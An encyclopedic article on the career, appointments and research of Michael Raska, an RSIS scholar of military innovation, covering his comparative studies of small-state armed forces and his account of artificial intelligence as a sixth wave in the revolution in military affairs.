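# Michael Raska: career, books and research on military innovation

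## Education and appointments: what the institutional records show

Michael Raska is a scholar of military innovation at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He studies how armed forces adopt new technology, chiefly in East Asia, and much of his writing since 2020 concerns artificial intelligence. His degrees are in international studies, international relations and public policy, and he came to military AI through older arguments about technology and war, not through computer science or law. In a November 2020 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, whose abstract is on his Routledge author page, he argued that AI is bringing a new wave of military change that spreads between countries along different paths from earlier waves. He wrote that it may affect some countries and regions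 far more than others, but is broad enough to change armed forces on every side of today's rivalries. He later edited *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023) with Richard Bitzinger, an RSIS colleague, and he advises an international commission on the responsible military use of AI.

### Military innovation and the revolution in military affairs

Military innovation means a significant change in how armed forces fight, through new concepts, organisation or technology. By this definition, an air force that buys a better aircraft but flies it exactly as it flew the old one has modernised without innovating. Raska argued in *Singapore's Approach to Military Modernization* (2019) that the key lesson of past cases is that a technical breakthrough does not guarantee success. Planners also have to decide which technologies matter, build them into new force structures and devise operational concepts,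 which are ideas about how units will use the equipment in a fight. He judged success by whether all this gives a government workable defence options and political effects.

Other scholars emphasise the same thing. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's description of a project by its associate professor Christopher Whyte, lasting advantage depends on an organisation's ability to turn a breakthrough into a capability that it can sustain and use in other missions. Innovation can also do harm. Kendrick Kuo, the subject of George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), studies the possibility that changes meant to strengthen a military leave it weaker. This is a current concern as defence ministries rush to buy drones and AI.

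The revolution in military affairs (RMA) is the idea that new technology, combined with new concepts and organisation, can transform the conduct of war. A common example is the German campaign in France in 1940. Both sides had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the Germans used theirs more effectively, largely because they massed their tanks in fast armoured divisions and let commanders act on their own judgement. An army can innovate many times without producing change on that scale. Most of Raska's recent work concerns whether AI amounts to such a revolution or is a set of useful tools that armies will absorb into familiar ways of fighting.

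### RSIS and the Military Transformations Programme

On Think Tanks, a platform that profiles policy institutes, dates RSIS to 1 January 2007, when the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS) became a full school of international studies. IDSS, now part of the school, appears to date from 1996, since CNA's *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026) describes a September 2026 lecture for the think tank's thirtieth anniversary. Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, spoke at the event and told his hosts that their job of giving policymakers deep and candid analysis is never done, as Devaraj reported in *RSIS must help Singapore stay one step ahead* (2026).

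IDSS is now a research centre of RSIS. On Think Tanks counts nine programmes there, in clusters on the Asia Pacific, the Malay Archipelago, and military and security affairs. That count is slightly out of date, since by July 2026 RSIS's *Centre Staff* listed a tenth programme, on humanitarian assistance and disaster relief.

Raska's programme belongs to the military cluster. According to RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme*, it dates from 2003, four years before the school took its present form, and aims to build expertise on how militaries develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies, for both policymakers and scholars. Its research on military innovation covers the new weapons and equipment that AI, autonomous systems or quantum technology might make possible by 2040. In research on military-strategic competition, its staff compare the strengths and weaknesses of armed forces and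 study how one side's technological edge affects regional stability. Research on governance and norms covers how militaries and states restrain the use of such technologies, through arms control, international law and informal norms. The programme also runs an annual conference, whose theme in November 2024 was arms control.

### Degrees and early posts

Raska earned a BA in international studies at Missouri Southern State University in 2000 and an MA in international relations at Yonsei University, in Seoul, in 2002. Both years come from Routledge. RSIS lists the first institution as Missouri Southern State College, which was its name until it became a university in 2003.

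Several short appointments followed, listed most fully in his RSIS staff profile, *Dr Michael Raska*. In 2003 he was a fellow of the air power programme at Yonsei's graduate school of international studies and joined the Young Leaders Program of Pacific Forum CSIS, a policy institute in Honolulu. In 2004 he held a fellowship at the Rothberg International School of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. From 2005 to 2006 he was a research analyst in the Center for Global Cooperation of the Samsung Economic Research Institute, the South Korean conglomerate's think tank. By the time he took this first analyst's post, he had studied or worked in both South Korea and Israel, the two countries he later compared in his doctorate.

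He received that doctorate, in public policy, in 2012 from the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, where he studied on a President's Graduate Fellowship. The profile has no entry for the years between the Samsung institute and 2012. Doctoral study presumably accounts for much of the gap, though neither RSIS nor Routledge gives the year he enrolled. In 2011, before he finished the doctorate, he published three journal articles, one on theories of the RMA, one on South Korea's military modernisation and one on Israel's nuclear policy.

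After his degree, he continued his training, mostly at American summer schools for people who teach or research strategy. He attended the Columbia and Cornell workshop on the analysis of military operations in 2012. In 2013 he attended a teaching seminar at Basin Harbor and a workshop in San Diego on technology and national security in China, and in 2014 the Hertog Summer Study Program. These entries are useful for dating the biographies that mention them.

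### From research fellow to assistant professor

RSIS does not give starting dates for his posts at the school, so the sequence has to be inferred from other evidence. His first RSIS commentary, on China's ballistic missiles, appeared on 21 February 2012, the year he finished his doctorate, though a commentary does not prove that he was already on the staff. Project Syndicate's *Michael Raska* lists him as a research fellow at IDSS. That description is undated, but the opinion service published only three columns by him, between 6 June 2012 and 10 February 2013, so it most likely dates from that period.

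He still had the same rank some years later, when the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, introduced him to a conference as a research fellow in the Military Transformations Programme. The institute's note is also undated, but it refers to the Hertog programme of 2014 and two books from 2015, so it is very unlikely to be earlier than mid-2014 and probably dates from 2015 or soon after.

By 25 March 2019 Raska was an assistant professor, the title RSIS gave him in its record of *How are Singapore's Armed Forces Innovating?* (2019). He therefore moved from research staff to faculty between about 2015 and March 2019. Routledge already calls him an assistant professor in the body of its biography, where the newest book is from 2015 and the newest training course from 2014. This weakly suggests that he moved early in that period, but a publisher can update a job title without changing the rest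 of the text, so it does not justify a narrower date.

### The coordinatorship

Raska also coordinated the programme for several years. Coordinating is a duty rather than an academic rank. RSIS's staff list for IDSS includes research fellows, assistant professors and senior fellows among the coordinators, and one of them, Sinderpal Singh, runs two programmes at once. A coordinator who hands over the job therefore keeps his academic post. RSIS's programme page doesn't describe the work, but the coordinator probably leads a small research team and is responsible for its annual conference, workshops and regular short papers. The programme's output around the end of Raska's tenure included a January 2023 workshop report on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, which he wrote with Bitzinger and Wichuta Teeratanabodee.

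Bitzinger held the post before him. He is a specialist in arms industries who had worked at the RAND Corporation and at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu. *Richard A. Bitzinger*, a biography from the Observer Research Foundation in India, lists him as senior fellow and coordinator of the programme but gives no years. It also names him as editor of a book on emerging military technologies to which Raska contributed a chapter, and Raska's RSIS profile still lists that chapter as forthcoming in 2014. Bitzinger was therefore probably coordinator in the mid-2010s, when Raska was a research fellow in the same programme. It is unclear whether Raska succeeded him directly. The two kept working together, first on China's arms exports and then on AI.

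The record of 25 March 2019 that lists Raska as an assistant professor also lists him as coordinator, and that is the earliest firm date for the second title. He still held it on 2 December 2021, when RSIS updated its entry for his *Modern war how to win without fighting*, and in early 2022, when the Associated Press quoted him in the article behind RSIS's *Singapore air show subdued 2 years into pandemic*. The last dated record of him as coordinator is from 4 April 2022, when RSIS updated a notice of his comments to *The Straits Times*. He was coordinator for at least three years and may have started well before 2019.

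His successor is Manoj Harjani, whose author notes on two papers about AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, help to date the change. *Is an AUKUS Expansion on the Cards?* (24 May 2023) lists him only as a research fellow with the programme, while *AUKUS Pillar II* (31 July 2024) lists him as research fellow and coordinator. An archived copy of *Manoj Harjani*, a biography from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, shows that he was already coordinator by 23 April 2024.

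The end of this range is better supported than the start. There is direct evidence that Harjani had the job by April 2024, but the inference that he lacked it in May 2023 rests on a title missing from an author's note, and such notes sometimes leave titles out. A cautious estimate puts the handover between April 2022 and April 2024, most likely in the last eleven months of that period. Later records agree. *Michael Raska*, a biography that the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Tallinn updated on 6 September 2024, lists him as an assistant professor in the programme without the coordinator's title. The event programme for ISIS Malaysia's April 2025 talk, *Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry*, lists Harjani as coordinator.

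According to RSIS's *Manoj Harjani*, Harjani had moved within RSIS from its Future Issues and Technology cluster, and before that he was a civil servant at Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry and its Centre for Strategic Futures, where he worked on long-term trends and scenario planning.

### Why the old title survives

Online profiles of Raska often still call him coordinator. In May 2026 the bookseller's page AbeBooks' *Michael Raska* gave him the title, at least two years after he had passed it on. The text mentions the 2023 book on AI, so it probably dates from around then, when the title may well have been correct. Coursalytics' *Michael Raska*, on a site that lists courses and their teachers, gives the same title in what reads like an older text, with a description of his interests that nearly matches Routledge's. Routledge's page calls him assistant professor and coordinator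 in the first line but only assistant professor in the biography below. ORF has kept Bitzinger's outdated title even longer.

A speaker or author sends in a biographical paragraph, the organisation posts it, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Such a paragraph can show that Raska held a post at some time, but not when he left. The newest book or course it mentions gives a rough earliest date for when it was written. Author's notes in dated papers are much better evidence because the publisher fixes them on the day of issue, and event programmes have the same advantage. The "last updated" stamps on RSIS's notices are the next best evidence. They show that his title was on the page that day, but not that anyone checked it.

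### Present post

RSIS's school-wide *Faculty and Research* list, its newest record of Raska's rank, still listed him as assistant professor on 15 June 2026. His own RSIS profile, as it stood in January 2026, places him in the Military Transformations Programme. So does the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) in its announcement of the non-resident fellowship he took up in 2025 alongside his Singapore post.

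The programme's page does not fit easily with these records. As of 21 July 2026, RSIS listed four staff members there: Harjani, the research fellow Tran Thi Bich, the associate research fellow Mei Ching Liu and the senior analyst Marine Ourahli. It did not list Raska. The page was probably not just out of date, since it had an entry for a visiting fellow who stayed from 15 May to 15 June 2026. But all four are research staff and Raska is faculty, so the page may simply leave faculty out. It also includes several of his publications among the programme's own, the latest from June 2025.

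The omission could mean that he no longer has a formal place in the programme, but it is poor evidence that he has left RSIS, because the faculty list included him only five weeks earlier. His absence from the first page of the IDSS staff list adds nothing, since that list runs to six pages. RSIS's *Programme Staff* list did include him in June 2026, but it is equally weak evidence that he still belongs to the programme. It put him next to specialists in interfaith studies, landscape change and terrorism in Indonesia, which looks more like database output than a team. He is most safely described as an assistant professor at RSIS as of June 2026, with his current tie to the programme unconfirmed.

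## Comparative case studies: the doctorate and the book on small states

Raska's early research compared how Israel and South Korea adopted ideas from the RMA. This work led to his doctorate and, after he added Singapore, to the only book he has written alone.

Raska's thesis is probably *Searching For New Security Paradigms: Israel and South Korea's Defense Transformation (1990-2011)* (2011), from the National University of Singapore's repository. The bibliographic entry names no author, but the details closely match Raska, who was a doctoral candidate at that university in March 2011, was working on both countries, and later described South Korean planners as "searching for a new strategic paradigm". The entry is dated a year before his degree, but students often submit in one year and graduate in the next. His article *RMA Diffusion Paths and Patterns in South Korea's Military Modernization*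 also appeared in 2011, in the *Korean Journal of Defense Analysis*.

### Israel and the doctrine of 2006

On 10 March 2011 Raska presented his work on Israel at the university's Middle East Institute. *Continuity and Change in Israel's Security Conceptions* (Raska and Stonaker, 2011) summarises the talk and, because Raska co-wrote it, is a good guide to his thinking at the time. He began by noting that Israel has never published a full national security strategy or military doctrine. It has worked from principles (deterrence, early warning and rapid manoeuvre) that gave the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) a habit of striking first and attacking quickly. Researchers therefore have to piece together Israeli military thought from these principles, arguments among officers and what the IDF did in its wars.

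Raska divided the history of Israeli RMA thinking into four phases. It began with the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise. In the 1980s officers debated the merits of offence and defence on a "saturated battlefield", where dense troops and weapons leave an attacker little room to manoeuvre. In the 1990s they worked on future battlefields and on Systemic Operational Design, a way of planning campaigns that treats the enemy as a system of connected parts. New concepts of operations followed in the 2000s.

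Two camps argued throughout the later phases. Traditionalists doubted that having advanced weapons ensured using them well, and pointed out that Israel could not force its enemies to end the conflict by military means alone. They also thought the IDF had little to learn from RMA theory, since it had used such methods in combat before anyone called them a revolution. Reformers considered Israel's old security concepts obsolete against guerrillas and "hybrid" opponents, who mix irregular and conventional methods. They wanted new operational concepts and organisations that could make use of the technology. Neither camp believed that equipment was enough, but they disagreed about whether Israel's basic ideas of how to fight needed replacing.

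According to Raska, the IDF took a fairly balanced, gradual approach for most of the 1990s. From the end of that decade, it increasingly tried to align its operations with the new ideas, and Systemic Operational Design shaped its 2006 concept of operations. Officers argued over whether the method and its language were too complicated to use in practice. In the summer of 2006, Israel fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in the Second Lebanon War, and the IDF then rethought its doctrine.

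The war was a poor test of the doctrine, which was only months old. A disappointing campaign could mean that the ideas were wrong, that few units had learned them, or that the government had set goals no doctrine could meet. Raska drew the safer conclusion that the war made the argument urgent and pushed the IDF to think again.

### Reverse asymmetry

Raska gave his clearest short definition of reverse asymmetry in *Creating Reverse Asymmetry* (2012), an RSIS commentary on the IDF. An armed force creates reverse asymmetry when it uses better technology and people to offset its smaller numbers. He developed the idea in a 2013 article of the same title for the newsletter of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, where he described it as the principle behind the IDF's newer defence concepts. In ordinary asymmetric warfare, a poorly equipped force avoids a modern army's strengths.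 Raska presumably calls this asymmetry "reverse" because the modern army is the outnumbered side.

His main example is Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon, which shows that a change can be modest for the army that makes it and still look revolutionary from abroad. Israel was the first country to use what Raska called "smart weapons" technologies in combat, including remotely piloted aircraft, integrated electronic warfare and precision munitions. The IDF had developed them largely to fix weaknesses exposed in 1973 and saw them as additions to a familiar way of fighting. American, European and Soviet strategists considered them much more significant, and the war influenced their debates about the future of warfare.

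The concept of reverse asymmetry works best when an outnumbered army faces other armies. In 2006 Israel had a larger and better equipped force than Hezbollah, so it had no shortage of numbers to offset. Hezbollah gained its advantage by hiding, dispersing and firing rockets at towns. Raska was aware of the problem, and wrote in the 2012 commentary that the IDF had to prepare for guerrilla and terrorist attacks, conventional war and ballistic missiles at the same time, and that political, economic and social pressures had reduced its effectiveness. These are reasons to doubt that the concept can describe Israel's whole military problem.

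### From two countries to three

An abstract for an RSIS luncheon seminar, almost certainly Raska's, compares the two countries. Both had studied and debated RMA concepts while rethinking their strategies, and had tried to exploit information technology. They differed in the pace, direction and scope of change, which the abstract attributes to how well each could adapt.

The book widened the comparison. RSIS first announced it as *Creating Reverse Asymmetry* (2015), but that phrase ended up in the subtitle of *Military Innovation in Small States* (2015). RSIS gives the publication date as 1 December 2015, while library catalogues list the book as *Military innovation in small states* (2016). Publishers often print the coming year in books released in December, which would explain why Raska's RSIS profile gives both years.

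In his introduction to *Military Innovation in Small States*, Raska set out four explanations of why armed forces change. Barry Posen emphasised civilian leaders, who force reform on reluctant officers when they feel threatened. Stephen Peter Rosen emphasised senior officers within a service who have a new vision of war and protect and promote younger officers who share it. Owen Cote and others saw rivalry between services as the main driver. Dima Adamsky and others emphasised culture, because armed forces can draw different doctrines from the same technology. Raska objected that this literature had mostly studied major changes by great powers. A scholar who counts only changes on that scale will find little to study in a small state, even if its forces have changed a good deal over twenty years.

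Raska asked how ideas about the revolution in military affairs (RMA) had shaped innovation in small states, and how those states had influenced the ideas. After a chapter on the history of RMA thinking, he devoted one chapter each to Israel, South Korea and Singapore, then compared them. According to *Military Innovation in Small States*, their paths were mostly evolutionary. Raska attributed their differences to how well each country adapted to changes in its security environment, how well it found and sustained niche innovations, and its strategic culture, meaning its inherited beliefs about the use of force.

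Singapore was a useful addition because it has never fought a war, whereas Israel has fought often and South Korean forces last gained serious combat experience in Vietnam. Raska's Singapore chapter, "A Structured Phased Evolution", covers the "3G+" transformation, named after the Singapore Armed Forces' label for their third-generation, networked force. If Singapore and Israel both changed step by step, combat experience alone does not determine whether change is gradual, though it may still affect the speed.

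### The model applied to South Korea

*South Korea's Military-Innovation Trajectories* (Raska, 2016) applies a model from the book to South Korea alone. The model has three dimensions, each with three levels. The chapter is part of *Breakthrough on the Peninsula*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level | South Korea by 2016 |
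|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Emulation: copying another military | Adaptation: adjusting existing doctrine | Innovation: devising new tactics, strategies and structures | Moving from emulation to selective adaptation |
| Technology | Speculation: studying and writing about new methods | Experimentation: funding and field exercises | Implementation: putting them into use | Experimentation, with slow implementation |
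| Organisation | Exploration: first attempts to build expertise | Modernisation: steady upgrades | Transformation: new forces displace old ones | "Modernisation plus" |

Raska took most of his framework from other scholars. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff had distinguished emulation, adaptation and innovation, and Thomas Mahnken had described the technological phases. Raska combined these ideas so that a country could be described as advancing on one dimension while lagging on another. He also borrowed the term "modernisation plus", which means that a force buys better equipment and changes some of its doctrine, organisation and training without fundamentally changing how it fights.

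South Korea's planners began by studying the American RMA debate in the 1990s. In 1998 the air force published a long-range vision that forecast a unified Korea by 2025, defended mainly by air and naval forces. The government's more concrete Defense Reform Plan 2020, published in September 2005, would cut the armed forces from 690,000 to 500,000 people, convert infantry units into mechanised ones and replace between a third and a half of the main weapon systems. To pay for this, the defence budget would grow by 11.1% a year until 2015 and 7.1% a year from then to 2020. The planners assumed that the threat from North Korea would shrink by 2020.

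The cost and timetable soon caused problems, and a 2009 revision scaled back some purchases and put more emphasis on North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. In March 2010 a North Korean submarine sank the corvette *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, and in November North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island. Seoul asked to postpone its takeover of wartime command from the United States. In March 2011 the defence ministry announced a new plan centred on prompt retaliation against the North.

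Raska concluded that South Korea's military had not undergone disruptive innovation. He blamed an army-dominated leadership that would not give up resources to the air force and navy, dependence on the American alliance, political division over North Korea and short-term management of defence. He also blamed culture, including Confucian respect for seniority and a habit of waiting for orders from above. The cultural argument is the weakest. Raska himself was puzzled that the information revolution had transformed South Korean society and business but hardly changed the army's thinking. A culture common to the whole country cannot easily explain why its companies innovate and its army does not. The army's power over budgets explains this difference better, because companies have nothing like it.

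### What three cases can show

A study of three countries is well suited to tracing how a particular decision came about. In South Korea, retaliation moved to the centre of defence policy within months of the 2010 attacks, and the new plan dealt with attacks of that kind, so it is reasonable to think the attacks caused the shift. Comparing the countries gives weaker evidence about causes. Israel and South Korea differ in combat experience, reliance on American forces, strategic culture and the balance between their armed services, among other things. Any of these could explain why Israel went further, and three cases are too few to separate their effects.

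Two of Raska's variables, the ability to adapt and the ability to sustain niche innovation, are very close to the outcome they are meant to explain. Saying that South Korea innovated slowly because it had low adaptability explains little unless adaptability can be judged separately, using evidence from before the reforms began. One possible indicator is how much freedom junior officers have to depart from a plan. Strategic culture is more clearly distinct from the outcome, but it is also harder to measure.

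The countries are also not independent of one another. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, made this point about Adamsky's study of the RMA in the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel, whose three cases Farley saw as parts of one larger story. The objection applies to Raska too, because American strategists studied Israel's 1982 war and South Korea then borrowed from the Americans. A study of how RMA ideas spread should examine such links, and Raska was right to ask about influence in both directions. The links are more of a problem when he explains the results by national characteristics, since South Korea may resemble the United States simply because it copied the Americans.

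The main finding, that change was mostly evolutionary, is believable but may not be specific to small states. Most armed forces change slowly most of the time, as Raska makes clear in his introduction. He also reserved "transformation" for cases where technology, doctrine and organisation all break with the past, a standard few countries of any size would meet. To show that small states are distinctive, he would need to compare them systematically with larger ones.

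South Korea is also an odd choice of small state. Raska put its economy at 11th in the world by nominal GDP in 2016, and its armed forces were many times larger than those of most European countries. One answer is to define a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship, as the book discussed in Universiteit Leiden's *Featured review* does. That would make South Korea small beside China or the United States, but not obviously beside North Korea, the enemy that dominates its defence planning.

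Other researchers also examined whether RMA theory was relevant to small states. *The RMA Theory and Small States*, a study from the Israeli security institute INSS, compared the theory with the strategies such states use to survive. Raska's answer probably applies best to rich countries with conscription, capable arms industries and serious threats nearby. Tuinman (2018), in *A European Small State Perspective on Change within Special Operations Forces*, used the same categories of emulation, adaptation and innovation to study Poland, Denmark and the Netherlands, which rely on collective defence. Tuinman found that capable special forces brought these countries political influence and standing abroad, which is a different purpose from offsetting a larger enemy's numbers. The shared categories do not confirm Raska's model, since Tuinman also took them from Farrell and Terriff.

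Secrecy limits all of this work. Israel has published no complete doctrine, and Raska's description of the alliance's 2013 strategy for deterring North Korea's nuclear weapons relied on an American general's testimony and press reports because the details were classified. The notes to his Korean chapter cite mainly English-language journals, defence magazines and think-tank studies. Such sources cover plans, budgets and public disputes much better than what units can do. They could make South Korea look more ambitious than it was, because reforms are documented more fully when they are announced than when they are abandoned. They could also omit disruptive changes in secret fields such as cyber operations, which would bias the study towards finding gradual change.

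Academic reviews of the book are hard to find, but later scholars have used it. *Israel's innovation as a main pillar of defence planning* (2024), a chapter by a researcher at Israel's BESA Center for Strategic Studies, applies Raska's model to Israel on all three dimensions. It attributes the results mainly to scarcity and a sense of having "no choice", which encourage improvisation, and secondarily to conscription, the reserves and close ties between the military and industry. Used this way, the model describes where a country stands but does not explain why. The chapter also treats the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as evidence of the limits on a small state with a tight budget and constant immediate threats. Because Raska contributed to the same edited volume, the chapter is only modest evidence of the model's wider influence.

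## Conceptual and historical analysis: from RMA waves to the AI wave

Raska's account of AI in warfare grew out of a history of RMA thinking that he has been revising since 2011. He divides this history into waves, which are phases in which strategists and armed forces take up the idea of a technological revolution in war, argue about it and try to act on it. The waves are therefore partly shifts in opinion, and they can produce debate and demands for funding even if fighting changes little.

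### The first five waves

In *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a paper for a December 2021 symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), Raska dated the first wave to the early 1980s. Soviet strategists had concluded that a "military-technical revolution" was under way, in response to American systems that combined sensors for finding targets with precise weapons for hitting them. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Soviet theorists thought these systems undermined their plans to fight NATO with superior numbers and successive echelons of troops. The later echelons would be of little use if NATO could find and destroy them on their way to the front.

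In the second wave, in the early 1990s, American strategists adapted the Soviet theory. Watts's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011) recounts that the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment began circulating a study by Andrew Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel, in 1992. Krepinevich explored whether the Soviets had been right that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would fundamentally change war. Watts dates the start of the Soviet discussion to the mid-1970s, some years before Raska's first wave.

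The 1991 Gulf War, with only about 100 hours of ground combat, had meanwhile brought the idea to a large audience. Raska calls the third wave, in the mid-to-late 1990s, "technophilic". One example is the "system of systems" that Admiral William Owens proposed in 1996. In *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (2025), Wirtz describes it as a network that could identify, track and destroy targets on any scale from one battlefield to the whole globe.

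The fourth wave was the "defense transformation" of the early 2000s, when the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld put some of these ideas into practice. The fifth was a reaction against them, and from about 2005 critics drew heavily on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Raska cites Lawrence Freedman's complaint that officials were justifying almost every defence proposal as a new way of thinking and fighting, which suggested disorientation more than strategy. He also cites Kevin Reynolds, who thought that budgets and unrealistic requirements were driving transformation.

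Raska attributes the disappointment to ambitions that nearly always exceeded the available technology, organisation and money. Armed forces mostly fitted digital equipment into the ships, aircraft and vehicles they already had. Some ideas matured, including network-centric warfare, in which units fight using shared data, but the result was a long series of small improvements. Sceptics also criticised planners for forgetting that enemies adapt.

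This explanation fits the fourth wave best, because that was when the Pentagon tried to carry out the ideas at scale. The first two waves were mainly theory, so a lack of money could not stop them in the same way. In his introduction to *Military Innovation in Small States*, Raska identifies three promises behind the RMA: a dramatic rise in combat effectiveness, an answer to the widening range of threats from conventional to irregular war, and a considerable advantage over states that did not take part. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan undermined the second promise most. American forces could still defeat a conventional army quickly, but that did not give them an answer to insurgents.

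### Two different sixth waves

Raska's count of the waves has changed. In 2011 he published *Five Waves of RMA Theory*, a twelve-page article in *Pointer*, the journal of the Singapore Armed Forces. Its five waves are probably the ones described above, since the doubts that make up the fifth were well established by 2011. In 2015 he called the second chapter of *Military Innovation in Small States* "The 'Six Waves' of RMA Theory, Process, and Debate". *The Sixth RMA Wave* appeared online in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on 25 November 2020, but Raska and others usually cite it as a 2021 work.

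"Sixth wave" probably means different things in the book and the article. In the later work it is the spread of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems since the mid-2010s, which Raska calls the AI wave or AI-RMA. The book came out in December 2015, too early to give much history of that. Its introduction describes a shift from industrial-age to information-age warfare and lists precision-guided weapons, surveillance, command networks, satellites and cyber capabilities. By 2021 Raska had added a third stage, "automation-age warfare", and in the NIDS paper he credited the idea of an AI-driven sixth wave to the article. Most likely, the sixth wave of 2015 was a later phase of the debate about information technology, and he reused the number after regrouping the earlier phases into five. The 2015 chapter title is therefore poor evidence that he predicted an AI revolution that early.

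### How the AI wave differs

The main political and strategic difference is China. In the 1990s the United States had no rival able to match its new forces. Raska argued in the NIDS paper that the United States now faces a peer that can carry out its own AI-RMA, for the first time in decades. He therefore asked whether Chinese or Russian programmes could cancel out the American one, instead of the usual question of whether this wave is "the one" that will break with past warfare. Both sides could transform their forces and end up no better off against each other. Rivalry also makes the technology spread faster, because each government is more afraid of waiting when its lead is small.

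Less than two years earlier, Raska (2020) had been much less impressed by China's arms makers. In *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*, he judged that they had only limited capacity for cutting-edge research and blamed corruption, fragmented bureaucracy, poor quality control and a lack of real competition. The two judgements are compatible if the important advances come from civilian companies. Raska wrote that Xi Jinping made integrating civilian and military development a national strategy in 2016, partly to get round such barriers.

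In earlier waves, large arms manufacturers drove most of the innovation. Now commercial firms develop AI, drones and 3D printing, and armed forces adapt them, a process Raska calls "spinning on". Commercial research and development worldwide is around ten times larger than military research, according to Insight Turkey's *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*. Raska infers that great powers cannot keep these technologies to themselves, and that advanced smaller states such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel can develop their own specialities.

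This is a difference of degree. As Wirtz points out, the British-American strategist Colin Gray had already observed in 1996 that the RMA depended largely on commercial technology and would therefore spread quickly. Raska conceded that earlier waves had used some civilian technology too.

The operational difference is more fundamental, and it is the most likely to mark a real break with the past, if there is one. Earlier systems gave commanders better information and more accurate weapons, while AI can take over part of the judgement by recommending targets or, in a lethal autonomous weapon, by selecting and attacking them. In a 2022 RSIS commentary, *The Future of Digital Warfare*, Raska wrote that cyber capabilities in the earlier waves "augmented, but did not alter, the use of force", and that the AI wave would be fundamentally different.

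### Enablers and constraints

The NIDS paper is mainly about air forces. Raska took from a RAND study a list of six kinds of AI with military uses:

- computer vision, for recognising objects in images
- language processing, for extracting intelligence from speech and text
- expert systems, which recommend actions from rules and data
- planning systems, for scheduling and allocating resources
- machine learning, for tasks where no expert knows the best tactics
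- robotics, which combines several of the others

One application is the "combat cloud", which pools data from many sources, identifies targets and assigns each to the best-placed aircraft, ship or submarine. Another is a "virtual backseater", an algorithm that runs an aircraft's sensors and navigation so the crew has less to do. Raska expected such systems to help at every step of the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

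As in his earlier work, Raska expected success to depend on more than technology. He identified the main enablers as sustained funding, expertise in both military and commercial laboratories, and institutions agile enough to change.

Several of the constraints are technical. AI systems have to cope with changing surroundings and unfamiliar tactics. They are also vulnerable to adversarial machine learning, in which an enemy feeds them false data to cause errors. For example, an air defence system might learn to ignore a real missile because someone had corrupted its training data. Raska suggested that the strategic effect of such deception could be more disruptive than the technology itself.

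Other constraints are organisational. A combat cloud works only if the army, navy, air force and cyber units can exchange data in real time, but each has its own battle management system. In the 2022 commentary, Raska compared the task to a massive corporate merger. He also pointed to Russia, whose performance in Ukraine had disproved the belief that it had successfully modernised its forces over the previous decade.

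### The edited books and research on Asian armies

Raska has done much of his work on these questions as an editor. *Security, Strategy and Military Change in the 21st Century* (Bekkevold, Bowers and Raska, 2015) examines how strategic thinking, military reform, operational adaptation and new technology interacted during a period of Asian growth, European austerity and an American shift towards Asia. It treats technology as one of several sources of change. The cases include China, Japan, India and Russia, one chapter covers both Britain and Germany, and the final part covers the United States and NATO. Raska wrote the introduction with his two co-editors. The book came out in April 2015, eight months before Raska's own book.

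Raska, Zysk and Bowers (2022) put technology at the centre of the next book, *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution*, which examines how large and small armed forces are trying to use AI, robotics and related technologies, and how these may affect future conflicts. Bitzinger co-wrote the introduction with them. According to the publisher, the chapters first appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Raska's chapter has the same title as his 2020 article, so the two should count as one piece of work.

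The other chapters cover the American services, China, Russia, Israel, Scandinavia and naval warfare, and not all of them support a strong version of his thesis. Bowers, his co-editor on both books, and Sarah Kirchberger titled their naval chapter "Not so disruptive after all". It is a useful corrective, because a technology that changes air combat may do much less for a fleet trying to control the sea.

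Raska co-edited the third book with Bitzinger. RSIS's launch notice, *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, describes the book's subject as the adoption and governance of AI and machine learning in defence. The subtitle describes the book as an assessment of military AI "strategies, capacities, and trajectories", and Raska had long used "trajectories" for the paths that countries take. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Military Transformations Programme jointly organised the launch on 12 June 2023.

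Raska also won a grant for a book comparing how selected East Asian armed forces develop and use AI. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Asian Armies* records an award of S$61,812 from the 2021 round of a research fund run by the university and Singapore's education ministry. The book was meant to help Singapore's defence planners notice new approaches to combat and question their established ideas.

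*Reimagining Defense Innovation* (Raska, 2024), a chapter on Singapore's defence AI, followed on 19 July 2024. It appeared in *The Very Long Game*, a collection of 25 national case studies that Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky assembled for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg. The cases range from the United States and China to Estonia and Greece. That breadth is useful for Raska's argument that AI is spreading well beyond the great powers, which needs evidence from other countries.

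### Objections to the thesis

Some scholars think AI is too unreliable for the role Raska gives it. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) cite his article as an example of the view that AI will bring a new RMA, with algorithms taking a greater part in planning and perhaps in command. They contrast it with work by Hunter and Bowen and by Johnson, who think current systems are too "brittle" to do more than monitor data and fly semi-autonomous drones under human supervision. Brittle systems perform well in conditions like those they were trained on and badly elsewhere, which is a serious weakness in war because the enemy tries to create unfamiliar conditions.

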